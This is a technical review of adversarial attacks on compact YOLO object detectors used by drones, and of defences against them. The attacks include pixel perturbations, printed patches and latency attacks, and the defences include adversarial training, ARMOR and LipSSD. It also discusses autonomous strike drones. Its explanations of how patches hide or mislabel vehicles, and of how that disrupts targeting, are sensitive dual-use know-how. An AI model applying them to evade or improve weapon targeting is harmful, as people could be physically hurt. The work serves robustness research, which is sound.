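# Adversarial robustness of lightweight real-time object detectors on drones and edge hardware

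## Detecting objects on a drone and how a detector is attacked

An object detector is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Drones use detectors for inspection, search and surveillance, and some armed drones now use them to steer. Many of these detectors belong to the YOLO ("you only look once") family, named for processing the whole picture in a single pass. Drones have little weight and battery to spare, so they run the small YOLO models, which have roughly 2 to 12 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models run on edge hardware, which is a computer located with the camera rather than in a remote data centre.

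Since 2013, researchers have studied how changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make neural networks of this kind return a wrong label with high confidence (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*). A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Robustness is the degree to which a network keeps its accuracy on such pictures. Researchers usually report both clean accuracy, on unaltered pictures, and robust accuracy, on pictures altered by a particular attack. The robust figure means very little unless they also name the attack and give its strength.

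### From one frame to a steering command

Software first scales each camera frame to a fixed size, commonly 640 by 640 pixels, and then passes it to the network. *Trajectory-Aware Adaptive Inference in Object Detection Models* (Papanikolaou, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) divides YOLOv8, a version still in wide use, into a backbone, a neck and three heads. The backbone is a stack of filters that turns the picture into maps of features, from edges and textures in the early layers to whole shapes in the late ones. The neck combines the fine maps with the coarse ones. The heads use the combined maps to produce the boxes, with one head each for small, medium and large objects.

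Each head makes predictions on a grid. A standard YOLO has three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 input pixels wide, so YOLOv8 produces 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidate boxes for a 640×640-pixel image. Cell size matters a great deal in images taken from the air. *SDD-YOLO* (Chen, Sa and colleagues, 2026) points out that an object 8 pixels wide shrinks to a single cell on the finest grid and loses all its geometry. Its detector searches the sky for drones from the ground, but the same arithmetic applies to a drone's camera looking down.

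Nearly all of the 8,400 candidates are useless, and many of the rest describe the same object. A score threshold removes the weak ones, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Du and colleagues used a score threshold of 0.5 and an overlap limit of 0.4. NMS takes longer when it receives more boxes, so an attacker can try to overload it. YOLO26, a recent version, does not use NMS. It is trained to match each object both to many candidates and to exactly one, but in use it keeps only the one-to-one part, so duplicates should not arise.

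Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a Swedish software company's account of its own system, describes how a drone uses the detector's boxes to steer. The software estimates the distance to an object from the size of its box and the known size of such objects, then converts the box into a position on the ground. It averages successive positions, giving more weight to detections with high confidence. Single estimates were off by 0.5% to 5%, and the average came within 1 to 2 metres of the true position. A scoring formula then ranks the detected objects, and a control loop running 30 to 50 times a second steers the drone towards the highest-ranked one. If the detector loses the object, the drone flies to the last stored position and keeps searching.

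Because of this memory, an attack has to work on most frames, from changing angles, for seconds at a time. A detector that fails on one frame in ten will hardly disturb such a system, because the average and the stored position make up for the missed frames. Most attack experiments score single images, so their success rates probably overstate the effect on a drone that tracks objects. The memory protects less against false boxes with high confidence, because the averaging gives them extra weight.

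### The loss and the score

Training needs a single number that says how wrong the network's output is, called the loss. For detectors it traditionally has three parts, which Chen and colleagues also list as the standard terms:

loss = a · (box loss) + b · (class loss) + c · (objectness loss)

The weights a, b and c set how much each loss counts. The box loss measures how badly a predicted box fits the true one. It is usually based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. The simplest version is 1 − IoU, which is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for boxes that do not overlap. The class loss grows when the network gives a low probability to the right label. The objectness loss measures how badly the network predicts whether a candidate contains an object. If the candidate does contain one and the network outputs an objectness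 of p, the loss is −log p, which is about 0.1 for p = 0.9 and 1.2 for p = 0.3. YOLOv3 has a separate objectness output. YOLOv8 removed it and uses the class scores to indicate both whether an object is present and what it is, so an attack that hides objects from YOLOv8 has to lower the class scores.

Training changes a detector's parameters to lower its loss on fixed pictures. Most attacks instead keep the parameters fixed and change the picture, either to raise the loss or to move one part of it in a chosen direction.

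The usual measure of accuracy is mAP50, mean average precision at 50% overlap. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true box that no higher-confidence prediction has already claimed. The predictions for each class are ranked by confidence, and precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far) are calculated at each step down the list. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and mAP50 is the mean over all classes.

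For example, a detector might make five predictions for four cars that are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. It finds the first two cars at a precision of 1 and the third at 3/4, and misses the fourth, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. If an attack hides the second car from the detector, the average precision falls to 0.42. If an attack instead adds one phantom car with the highest confidence, it falls to 0.48. Missing a real car and detecting a phantom are very different failures for a drone, but they lower the score by similar amounts. Average precision also does not account for time.

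A stricter variant of mAP50 averages the score over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On Chen and colleagues' aerial test images, the smallest YOLO26 model scored 78.6% on mAP50 but only 40.3% on the stricter measure, so scores from different papers are comparable only when they use the same thresholds.

### What the hardware allows

These computers are mostly modules from Nvidia's Jetson series, which Nvidia offers for drones in versions from the Jetson Orin Nano Super up to the Jetson Thor. The Orin Nano has at most 8 gigabytes of memory, shared between the processor and the graphics unit, and draws 7 to 25 watts. The Thor has 128 gigabytes and can draw 130 watts, a heavy load for a small drone's battery.

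Papanikolaou and colleagues give the sizes of the YOLOv8 variants, and Chen and colleagues give the size of the smallest YOLO26. The last column is the number of parameters multiplied by four bytes, the usual storage for each parameter before any rounding.

| Detector | Parameters | Storage for the parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 nano | 2.50 million | 10 megabytes | Chen and colleagues |
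| YOLOv8 nano | 3.16 million | 13 megabytes | Papanikolaou and colleagues |
| YOLOv8 small | 11.17 million | 45 megabytes | Papanikolaou and colleagues |
| YOLOv8 medium | 25.9 million | 104 megabytes | Papanikolaou and colleagues |

Drones run nano models mainly because processing time is limited, and ultimately because power is. Storage is not the constraint, since even the medium variant would fit many times over into 8 gigabytes. At 30 frames per second, the computer has a frame budget of 33.3 milliseconds to process each frame. Scaleout ran YOLOv8 nano on an Orin Nano and set a limit of 30 milliseconds at a flying speed of about 20 metres per second, because the drone covers 60 centimetres in that time and the error in the estimated position grows with the delay. The company reports that the system held about 30 milliseconds throughout its field test. If the steps run one after another,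 that leaves about 3 milliseconds per frame for any defence. Scaleout had already compiled the network into an inference engine, a version optimised for the particular chip, often with numbers rounded to lower precision.

Larger models are more accurate on clean pictures but need much more computation. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the largest YOLO26 model reached a mAP50 of 91.1%, against 78.6% for the nano model, but it needed 255 billion arithmetic operations per picture, against under 6 billion. On a 25-core server processor, the large model ran at 2.5 frames per second and the nano model at 30 to 35, depending on which of their two tables is used. They did not time either model on edge hardware, nor did they measure their estimated 20% to 30% reduction in delay from dropping NMS on small chips.

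Older YOLO versions remain in use alongside newer ones. Scaleout's drone flew with YOLOv8 nano in 2026, and YOLOv5 nano still serves as a baseline. Papanikolaou and colleagues, who work with unmanned boats, preferred YOLOv8 to the later YOLO11 because YOLOv8 has wide support from industry and chip makers, and because YOLO11's attention layers need larger and more varied training data. Defenders and attackers therefore both have to consider several generations at once.

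### Aims and means of an attack

Attacks on detectors have different goals. A hiding attack pushes a real object's score below the threshold, which removes its box. A mislabelling attack keeps the box but changes the label, which could be enough to defeat a system like Scaleout's. If the ranking depends on the object's class, a radar vehicle labelled as an ordinary truck drops down the list. The distance estimate also goes wrong, because it relies on the known size of objects in that class. Other attacks make the detector report objects that aren't there. Latency attacks target the detector's speed rather than its accuracy, for example by flooding NMS with candidate boxes until the output arrives too late to be useful.

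Attacks also differ in how they reach the network, and for a drone this matters more. A pixel perturbation changes the digital image itself, usually altering every pixel slightly. Its strength is set by the perturbation budget, written epsilon, which is the most any pixel may change. With a budget of 8/255 and brightness values from 0 to 255, a pixel of value 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a difference few people would notice.

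The standard way to search for the worst perturbation within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD takes a small step in that direction for all pixels at once, puts back any pixel that has left its permitted range, and repeats:

x ← P( x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) )

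Here x is the altered picture, α the size of the step and P the operation that returns each pixel to within epsilon of its original value. The procedure needs the network's parameters, which makes it a white-box attack. An attacker who lacks them can compute the perturbation on another network and hope that it also works on the target, which is known as transfer.

An attacker who wants to perturb pixels has to intercept the image between the camera and the network, so Du and colleagues conclude that digital attacks are mainly useful for producing training examples. The argument is stronger for a drone, because someone with that much control over its software could just delete the detector's bounding boxes, and a drone that flies without a radio link gives an attacker no way to reach that software during flight. PGD at a stated epsilon is best understood as a measure of how easily the network's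 output changes, under conditions that other laboratories can repeat.

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker prints and places on or near an object, so the attack needs no access to the drone. The pattern can use any colour, so epsilon does not apply, and the patch's size and position limit the attack instead. The patch also has to work despite printing, sunlight, blur, distance and changing viewing angles. Patches, along with camouflage and decoys, are the plausible threat to a drone. Robustness against small pixel changes does not guarantee robustness against patches, so results for the two should not be treated as interchangeable.

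Du and colleagues name two situations in which a white-box attacker, who knows the network, is realistic: the detector comes from an open-source release, or the attacker obtains a copy and reverse-engineers it. Both apply to drones. YOLO models are public, companies sell ready-made models (the modules in Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* come with reference models for drones), and drones crash in places where the other side can collect them.

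### Printed patches seen from the air

Du and colleagues carried out one of the first physical tests from overhead, and it is still useful because they measured the same attack on screen and outdoors. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector that had been retrained to find cars from above and had a mAP50 of 0.50. They filmed a car park from a drone at 60 metres and a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up. They had full knowledge of the detector and optimised patterns to lower its objectness scores. One type of pattern, about the size of an A0 poster, covered part of a car's roof. The other was a set of three strips on the ground around the car.

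Digitally inserting the roof pattern into the test pictures lowered objectness by an average of 71% in the side street and 88% in the car park. Random patterns of the same size lowered it by 29% and 51%, so a good part of the effect comes from simply covering the roof.

Outdoors, the team put printed patterns on or around three cars. The cars' scores fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the scene and the light. In the car park, the blue car lost about four fifths of its score and the white one only a quarter. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a car that starts at 0.9 is still detected if it loses a quarter of its score, but not if it loses two thirds. Digital tests are also a poor guide to which patch will work outdoors. The strips on the ground beat the roof pattern in the simulated side street but did worse in the real one, where the white car in the sun kept 75% of its score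 with the strips and 29% with the roof pattern.

The outdoor tests used only optimised patterns, with no random ones for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the pattern and how much from hiding the roof. They also kept the viewpoint at a fixed height, whereas a drone closing in on an object sees it from many distances. With a lens that covers 60 degrees and an image 640 pixels wide, a 4.5-metre car 60 metres away is roughly 42 pixels long, and an A0 sheet on its roof is about 11. At 300 metres the car is about 8 pixels long and the sheet 2, which is too small to show any detail of the pattern, so printed patches of this size work only at short range unless the drone carries a telephoto lens.

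*Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, gives little reason to think that detectors newer than YOLOv3 resist attacks better. It reports patches that target the box and class parts of the YOLOv8 loss together and cause both missed and false detections. On MAR20, a dataset of aircraft images, the patches had an average success rate of 78.86%, far above that of random noise. When the team tried patches on YOLOv8 variants other than the one they had optimised them for, the average success rate stayed above 65%.

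The transfer figure is more worrying because it suggests that an attacker need not know which size of YOLOv8 a drone runs. However, it covers only one family of detectors, and Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that patches made for YOLOv2 transferred poorly to YOLOv3 and to Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. The Beijing experiment was also run on a dataset. Du and colleagues found that patches worked less well in physical tests than in digital ones, so printed patches would probably produce lower numbers.

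### Strike drones with Jetson modules

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on August 24. According to Semafor's article on that investigation, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop.

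Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, presents the evidence for autonomy from Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators. The cheap Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the roughly six in the group transmitted. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. The module from the fatal drone was unencrypted, and the experts said they could view the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed which kinds of object it could recognise. They infer that an operator sends the drone to a place such as a petrol station, and that the software selects the exact target, such as propane tanks, near the end of the flight.

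Some of this account comes only from one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed Jetson modules in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The hardware is well documented. Ukraine's military intelligence keeps a public database of components from Russian weapons, and DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) counts the Molniya as the fourth Russian weapon type in which Ukrainian investigators have found the module. DroneXL notes that a missing antenna alone would prove little, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates on a conventional autopilot, but such a drone would not need a Jetson. Meduza's summary does not identify the neural network, though a compact YOLO or something similar is a reasonable guess.

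The strike also failed by the system's own standard, without anyone deceiving the drone. The drone hit a wall instead of flying around an apartment building, and it exploded near people sheltering there.

In the other well-described case, the model is known but the circumstances are less clear. In January 2026, at a test range in Sweden, a drone running Scaleout's software detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it. The headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of that report, mentions a pilot on standby and a radio link that stayed up throughout. Scaleout's article, the source for the YOLOv8 nano model and the Orin Nano hardware,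 describes an arctic test in which the drone pursued its target with no operator in the loop. The two accounts name different aircraft, ALMA and Airolit S1, and may describe different flights.

Full autonomy is still the exception. Meduza notes that both armies have so far used machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of the flight, after a person has chosen the target. That stretch also depends on a small onboard network. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian systems that run on small, inexpensive chips and lock on to targets up to 2 kilometres away.

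There is no good public evidence that anyone has deliberately deceived such a detector in combat. Other kinds of deception are common in this war: Russia sends unarmed decoy drones along with its armed ones, and fits the decoys with a lens that imitates the armed drones' radar signature. That deceives radar and the people who read it. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should now aim deception at the automated chain of sensing and classification, but says of his own idea: "The effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result." Maurin served at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes decoys, so he has both the contacts to hear of a success and a commercial reason to mention one. His caution is fairly strong evidence that no such success was widely known by October 2026. It is weaker evidence that none has happened, since anyone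 with a pattern that works would want to keep it secret.

Maurin also expects any advantage to be brief, because a classifier trained on confirmed examples of a fake will learn to label it as one. Scaleout has built its system around this kind of updating. Ground stations retrain the detector on the camouflage and new targets that their own drones meet, then share the improved parameters with other units, so a deception would work until the next round of training. Laboratories try to get ahead of attackers by adding attacks to the training data before anyone has used them.

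## Adversarial training of compact detectors

Adversarial training means attacking a network while it is still learning and teaching it the right answer for each attacked picture. The aim is usually written as a minimum over a maximum:

min(θ) E[ max(δ) L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ], with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here f is the detector, θ its parameters, x an image, y the true boxes and labels, δ the perturbation, L the detection loss and E the average over the training images. The inner maximization finds the perturbation within the budget that most harms the current network, and the outer minimization finds parameters that keep the loss low despite it. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a network of realistic size, so training programs approximate it, usually with a few steps of PGD.

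### One training step and its cost

The program draws a batch of labelled images and shifts every pixel by a random amount within the budget. It then runs K steps of PGD to raise the loss, holding the parameters fixed. It computes the detection loss on the attacked images, using the original boxes and labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. Because the perturbations suit the old parameters, the program discards them and makes new ones for the next batch.

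An ordinary training update takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Each attack step adds roughly one more of each, so an update with four steps takes about five times as much computation, and one with ten steps about eleven times. The two standard recipes for detectors save time by taking a single large step for each part of the loss. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, justify the single step with earlier work on classifiers, in which training with one step from a random starting point protected as well as training with several.

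The extra computation for adversarial training all happens on the training computer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Can't Slow me Down*, 2024) trained their detectors on a workstation with eight desktop graphics cards, then timed them on a Jetson Orin NX. YOLOv5 small, compiled into an inference engine, took 19.2 milliseconds per picture after normal training and 20.0 after adversarial training. YOLOv8 small took 18.2 and 18.0. They timed their own variant, which concentrates the attack on the background, but any recipe that changes only the parameter values should also leave inference time nearly unchanged.

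For a drone with about 3 milliseconds to spare per frame, the main attraction of adversarial training is that it doesn't slow the detector down. Defences that run several networks on every frame are far slower. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a small YOLO model at 66.9 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, and ten generated variants of it running together at 5.4, or about 185 milliseconds per frame. They also note the usual objection to adversarial training, that the network can overfit to the attacks it trained on.

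### When the class and box losses disagree

An image classifier gives one label per picture, so an attack has one loss to raise. A detector's loss is a sum of terms, including a class loss and a box loss, whose gradients can point in different directions at the same pixel. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared these two gradients on the same pictures and found that they differed in size and often in direction. But the two tasks share a backbone, so an attack on either loss alone also made the other task's predictions worse.

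Suppose that brightening one pixel by one level raises the class loss by 0.05 and lowers the box loss by 0.04. An attack that maximizes the sum of the two losses will brighten the pixel, because the total rises by 0.01, even though this makes the boxes easier to predict. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so if the class gradient is ten times larger at almost every pixel, PGD mostly follows the class loss, and the box predictions get little training against attacks aimed at them.

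Zhang and Wang's multi-task training (MTD) creates two adversarial versions of each image, one to increase the classification loss and the other to increase the bounding-box loss. It then trains on the version with the higher total loss.

MTD was tested on SSD, an older single-pass detector, using Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks on the class loss cut the mAP50 of a normally trained SSD from 72.1% to 1.5%, and attacks on the box loss cut it to 0.0%. After MTD, the scores under the same attacks were 29.1% and 31.9%. Training against the summed loss gave lower scores of 18.3% and 27.2%, and it also did worse on clean images, with 38.7% compared with 48.0% for MTD.

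This result is slightly odd because training lowers the total loss, so an attack on the total loss should be the most useful one to train against, and MTD considers only a narrower set of attacks. The argument about conflicting gradients makes the result plausible, but the case for MTD rests on experiments. The later *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also reports that attacking the total loss works badly, and it adopts the same rule of keeping the stronger of two attacks. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) addresses a related problem, which is that a single term such as −log p can grow without limit as p approaches 0 and swamp the rest. The method caps each task's loss, so raising a term beyond its cap does not strengthen the attack.

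In Choi and Tian's experiments on YOLOv4, however, the attacks that MTD trains against were the least harmful. MTD uses attacks on the class and box losses, but not on YOLOv4's separate objectness output. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, the undefended detector had a mAP50 of 80.1%. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 lowered this by 9.6 points when aimed at the class loss, 10.7 when aimed at the box loss and 55.8 when aimed at objectness.

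Objectness-oriented training adds the missing attack on objectness. It makes three adversarial versions of each image, one for each loss, and trains the detector on the version with the highest total loss together with the clean original. A variant trains on objectness attacks alone. The table gives mAP50 under a ten-step attack on objectness with a budget of 4/255. The second dataset in the table is a selection of traffic-related photographs.

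| Training of YOLOv4 | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28.4% | 22.2% |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 39.7% | 34.6% |
| MTD | 36.1% | 33.3% |
| Objectness attacks only | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Strongest of three attacks | 42.3% | 34.8% |

In Choi and Tian's results, training with the plain summed loss beats MTD on both datasets. Training on objectness attacks alone is clearly best on KITTI, but on the traffic photographs the four hardened detectors are within 1.5 points of each other. Choi and Tian do not report clean accuracy for any of the hardened models, so the table does not show how much the extra robustness reduced it.

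The disagreement probably arises because the detectors represent the presence of an object differently. YOLOv4's class and box losses count only the candidates that contain a real object, while its objectness loss covers every candidate, including the empty background where phantom objects can appear. SSD has no objectness output and treats "background" as another class, so an attack on its class loss already has the same effect as an attack on YOLOv4's objectness loss. YOLOv8 has no objectness output either, so MTD probably suits it better than it suits YOLOv4 or YOLOv5.

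### The price in clean accuracy

Wang and colleagues applied both methods to three small YOLO models, so their experiment is the most direct evidence on compact detectors. They used Pascal VOC, the larger photograph collection COCO, and the driving-scene dataset BDD. The table gives mAP50 on clean images, and its last column shows the share of the original score lost with MTD.

| Detector | Dataset | Normal | MTD | Objectness-oriented | Relative loss, MTD |
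|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | VOC | 55.8% | 38.3% | 35.8% | 31% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | COCO | 36.5% | 24.9% | 23.9% | 32% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | BDD | 30.4% | 16.1% | 16.9% | 47% |
| YOLOv5 small | VOC | 73.3% | 57.7% | 55.9% | 21% |
| YOLOv5 small | COCO | 51.3% | 40.5% | 38.1% | 21% |
| YOLOv5 small | BDD | 50.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% | 33% |
| YOLOv8 small | VOC | 82.5% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 17% |
| YOLOv8 small | COCO | 57.7% | 43.6% | 42.2% | 24% |
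| YOLOv8 small | BDD | 53.4% | 36.1% | 37.1% | 32% |

These losses are large, and a drone would incur them on every flight, whether or not it was attacked. The choice of training recipe changes them by only 2.5 points at most.

The figures are worse than they look because the perturbation budget was so small. Wang and colleagues trained with four PGD steps and a perturbation of only 1/255, which is one brightness level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. Zhang and Wang's SSD, trained with a budget of 8/255, lost a third of its clean score on VOC. The networks and training schedules differ too much for a proper comparison, but a compact YOLO trained at 4/255 or 8/255 would probably lose more than the table shows.

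BDD is the dataset most like a drone's view, since it has many small vehicles and pedestrians against a large background. All three detectors lost the largest share of their accuracy there, from about a third to nearly half. Zhang and Wang's failure cases had already included small objects. YOLOv3-tiny lost fewer points on BDD than on VOC (14.3 against 17.5), but they were a larger share of a much lower starting score. The two newer models lost both more points and a larger share on BDD. None of the three datasets is aerial, so these results don't show how much accuracy a detector looking straight down would lose, but I expect the loss to be closer to the BDD figures than the VOC ones.

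YOLOv3-tiny lost the largest share of its accuracy, but the parameter counts do not support a link between smaller networks and larger losses. YOLOv3-tiny has roughly 8.8 million parameters, more than YOLOv5 small, which has roughly 7.2 million. YOLOv8 small is the largest of the three, at 11.17 million, and it lost a bigger share than YOLOv5 small on COCO. YOLOv3-tiny is also the oldest design and the least accurate to begin with, which could explain its losses.

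It is less clear why clean accuracy falls. Dong, Wei and Lin, in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, attribute the drop to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. One source of conflict is batch normalisation, a step in most modern networks that rescales each layer's values by their mean and spread across the batch. Attacked images have different means and spreads from clean ones, so *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* uses two sets of batch normalisation.

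Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, found a cruder remedy when they repeated MTD on SSD, which was to remove batch normalisation. This raised the hardened detector's score on clean VOC pictures from 46.6% to 64.1%, compared with 78.7% for a normally trained SSD, and made it more robust against every attack they tried. They seem to have changed the optimiser at the same time, so batch normalisation may not explain the whole gap. The 17.5-point gain came from details of the training set-up and is larger than the accuracy YOLOv8 small lost to MTD on VOC. Some of the loss in the table above may therefore be avoidable too, although YOLO models rely on batch normalisation and nobody in this group of papers has tried removing it from one.

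The table also does not show how much protection these detectors gained, in return for their lost accuracy, against attacks that hide or mislabel objects, because Wang and colleagues tested them only with latency attacks.

### Training against patches

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made patches that hide people from YOLOv10b, a mid-sized model of about 19 million parameters. They pasted the finished patches onto a quarter of the people in the training pictures and trained the detector as usual. They then optimised new patches against the hardened detector and trained again, continuing this cycle for five rounds.

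On clean images, average precision for people fell only slightly on the stricter measure, from 0.59 to 0.58. The updates also take little compute, because the patches are made before training starts and no attack has to run inside the training loop.

Training a detector on a few fixed adversarial patches gives it only narrow protection. In experiments by Bayer and colleagues, each hardened detector resisted the first generation of patches better than the original did, but patches optimised against hardened detectors did more damage on average than the first ones. When each training round used only its latest patch, new patches lowered average precision by 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16, compared with plain grey squares of the same size. Training on three patches per round and keeping all the earlier ones helped, but Bayer and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training alone is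 not enough. A few fixed patches are a poor approximation of the inner maximum in the min-max objective, because an attacker can always optimise another patch.

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) avoid optimised patches. They address a shortage of labelled data, which is a realistic problem for drones because a team at a new site may have only a few hundred labelled pictures. They tried fine-tuning with conventional adversarial training, including MTD, on this little data, but dropped it as highly unstable and did not publish the scores.

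ARMOR trains the detector in three phases. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on pictures with simulated weather added. The second blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a square of random pixels in the middle of each object, so that the network has to recognise a partly covered car from the car itself. A network trained only on these pictures starts to treat anything that isn't black as an object, so the third phase mixes the original pictures back in. After training, the detector receives normal camera frames with no additional step at run time, though the team gives no timings.

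The main test used the side street that Du and colleagues had filmed, with 780 images for training, 63 for testing, and patches on car roofs. A transferred patch was optimised against the undefended detector, and a defence-aware patch against the hardened one. The scores below are the detector's average confidence on real cars. A car needs a score of about 0.5 to count as detected.

| Test | Patch | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
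|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, YOLOv3 | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street, YOLOv3 | Transferred | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Side street, YOLOv3 | Defence-aware | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Side street, YOLOv3 | Transferred, printed | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Car park from a drone, YOLOv3 | None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park from a drone, YOLOv3 | Defence-aware | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| YOLO11 nano | None | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
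| YOLO11 nano | Transferred from YOLOv3 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The printed patches matter most for a drone. Against defence-aware patches in the side street, training with random patches alone raised confidence from 0.14 to 0.25. Adding the masked phase, with its black backgrounds, accounted for most of the improvement, raising confidence to 0.59. The ARMOR team also tried stronger variants of the defence-aware attack. The most effective started from a random pattern and lowered average confidence to 0.48, just below the detection threshold.

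ARMOR's advantage is smaller when measured by average precision. Under the defence-aware patch, it scored 0.97 and the fine-tuned detector scored 0.95. The fine-tuned detector's confidence in the cars had fallen to 0.14, but they still ranked above nearly everything else in the picture. On this street, at least, much of ARMOR's advantage therefore consists of keeping confidence scores above a fixed threshold. A lower threshold might have recovered most of the cars without special training, but the team did not test this, and a threshold that low could let in false detections elsewhere.

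The team's explanation is that ARMOR confines the network to features that belong to the object, but their geometric evidence for this is thin. They estimate that the network's internal representation has 1.64 effective dimensions with ARMOR and 1.74 without it, and both estimates have a standard deviation above 0.5.

The only evidence on compact detectors is in the last two rows of the table. YOLO11 nano has 3 million parameters, compared with over 60 million for YOLOv3. The test of the nano model was mild because it used only a patch made for YOLOv3, which lowered the fine-tuned version's score by just 0.11. Nobody optimised a patch against the hardened nano model. ARMOR may also perform worse on moving cameras. On toy cars with motion blur and no patch, its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector, perhaps because a blurred car lacks the features that ARMOR relies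 on.

### Limiting sensitivity by design

In LipSSD, Lébé and colleagues limit how much the network's class scores can change when the image changes, rather than training it on attacks. A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. In a chain of layers these constants multiply, so twenty layers that can each double a change could together enlarge it about a million times. If every layer has a constant of 1, the whole chain does too.

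A convolution is a linear operation, and its largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input. Dividing the weights by that value brings the layer's Lipschitz constant down to 1, but other inputs then shrink at every layer and the useful signal fades. LipSSD instead pushes all the singular values towards 1 by repeatedly replacing the weight matrix M with 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.94 after one round and 0.995 after two. The usual activation function sets negative values to zero, but LipSSD uses one that sorts values within small groups and so loses no information.

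LipSSD does not constrain the part that predicts boxes, so it cannot guarantee that a detection will survive an attack. A temperature setting in the class loss trades clean accuracy against robustness, and a looser variant, SLipSSD, rescales the layers to regain accuracy. The table shows mAP50 for three datasets. LARD contains simulated views of runways from approaching aircraft, usually with one very small runway per image.

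| Dataset and budget | Detector | Clean | Attack on class loss | Hiding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1% | 7.4% | 19.5% |
| VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6% | 16.6% | 37.4% |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8% | 22.9% | 32.7% |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0% | 53.8% | 76.3% |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8% | 65.3% | 75.9% |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1% | 2.6% | 16.0% |
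| LARD, 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8% | 22.4% | 47.7% |

The KITTI rows seem to show robustness with almost no drawback, but the perturbation budgets are small. They limit the length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1), not the change at each pixel. Spread evenly over a KITTI picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, a budget of 1 is about a seventh of one brightness level. An attacker can concentrate it on fewer pixels, but even a patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes every colour value by half the brightness scale has a length of about 17, far above these budgets. Lébé and colleagues did not test patches, and their results give little reason to expect protection against them. On LARD, the closest of the three datasets to an aerial view, LipSSD kept its clean accuracy but still lost about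 three quarters of its score when the attack targeted the class loss.

Adversarial training also gave more robustness for a similar loss of clean accuracy. On VOC with a budget of 5, SSD with MTD and no batch normalisation scored 64.1% on clean pictures and 33.1% under the hiding attack, while SLipSSD without adversarial training scored 65.1% and 7.3%. SLipSSD trained with MTD scored 61.2% on clean pictures. It did slightly worse than MTD alone against the two attacks used in training, but better against the four new ones, including a mislabelling attack under which it scored 53.7% and MTD alone scored 38.4%. If that holds for other detectors, SLipSSD's constraint could reduce the overfitting that Wu and colleagues warn about.

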